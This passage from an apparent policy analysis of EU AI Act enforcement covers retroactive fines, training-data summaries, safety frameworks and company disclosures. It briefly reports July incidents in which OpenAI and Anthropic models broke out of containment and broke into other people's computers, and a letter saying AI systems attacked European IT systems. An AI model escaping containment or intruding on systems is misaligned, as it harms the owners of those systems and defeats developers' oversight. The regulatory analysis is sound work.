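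Fining OpenAI or Anthropic for the July incidents would also raise a problem of retroactivity. The duties already applied when the models broke out, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, and EU law generally forbids a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission could avoid this objection by focusing on failings that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected, or on poor answers to its requests.

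It is also unclear where the harm occurred. Uuk reports that the November open letter to EU leaders said AI systems had attacked European IT systems that year. The Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic that month where the EU had been affected. Damage in Europe would make a case easier to explain politically and help show that the risk was at EU level.

### Have companies changed what they do?

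The clearest change is that most of the largest developers began to publish training summaries as the date when fines could begin approached. No other law uses the Commission's template, and Meta and DeepSeek published summaries without signing the Code, so the AI Act is by far the best explanation.

The Act has led companies to publish summaries, but these received middling grades and domain lists were missing. It has not yet led companies to disclose the information they most wanted to keep private.

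Changes to companies' safety frameworks are harder to credit to the EU. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code made it one of the four compulsory risks. The timing is consistent with the Code having influenced Google, but the company had studied manipulation for years and may have planned the change anyway. OpenAI's account of how its safety work matched the Code shows that the company wanted the AI Office to see a match, but not that it had changed any of the work.

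Publication alone is also poor evidence that EU rules influenced a developer. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and Meta published a safety report for Muse Spark without having signed the Code.

Repeating the 2025 study in which Lily Stelling and her colleagues scored company frameworks would be a better test. If signatories' scores on points that the Code addresses, such as internal audit, rose faster than non-signatories' scores, the Code would be a likely cause. A rise across both groups could equally come from California's law or from the companies' own fear of their newer models.

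Access for public authorities improved before anyone could compel it. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission its cybersecurity model, perhaps to be on good terms with its future regulator. Sharecast News reported that OpenAI was also offering the model to European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities, so the offer made commercial sense too.

The advance notice of the July incidents is somewhat stronger evidence. Without a supervisor in Brussels and a legal duty to report, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had less reason to brief the Commission before telling the public. The Act's effect on the safety of their tests is much less certain. Companies whose models have just broken into other people's computers have many other reasons to improve containment, including lawsuits and embarrassment. The two companies' answers to the Commission's November questions should describe what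 they changed and when, but are confidential.
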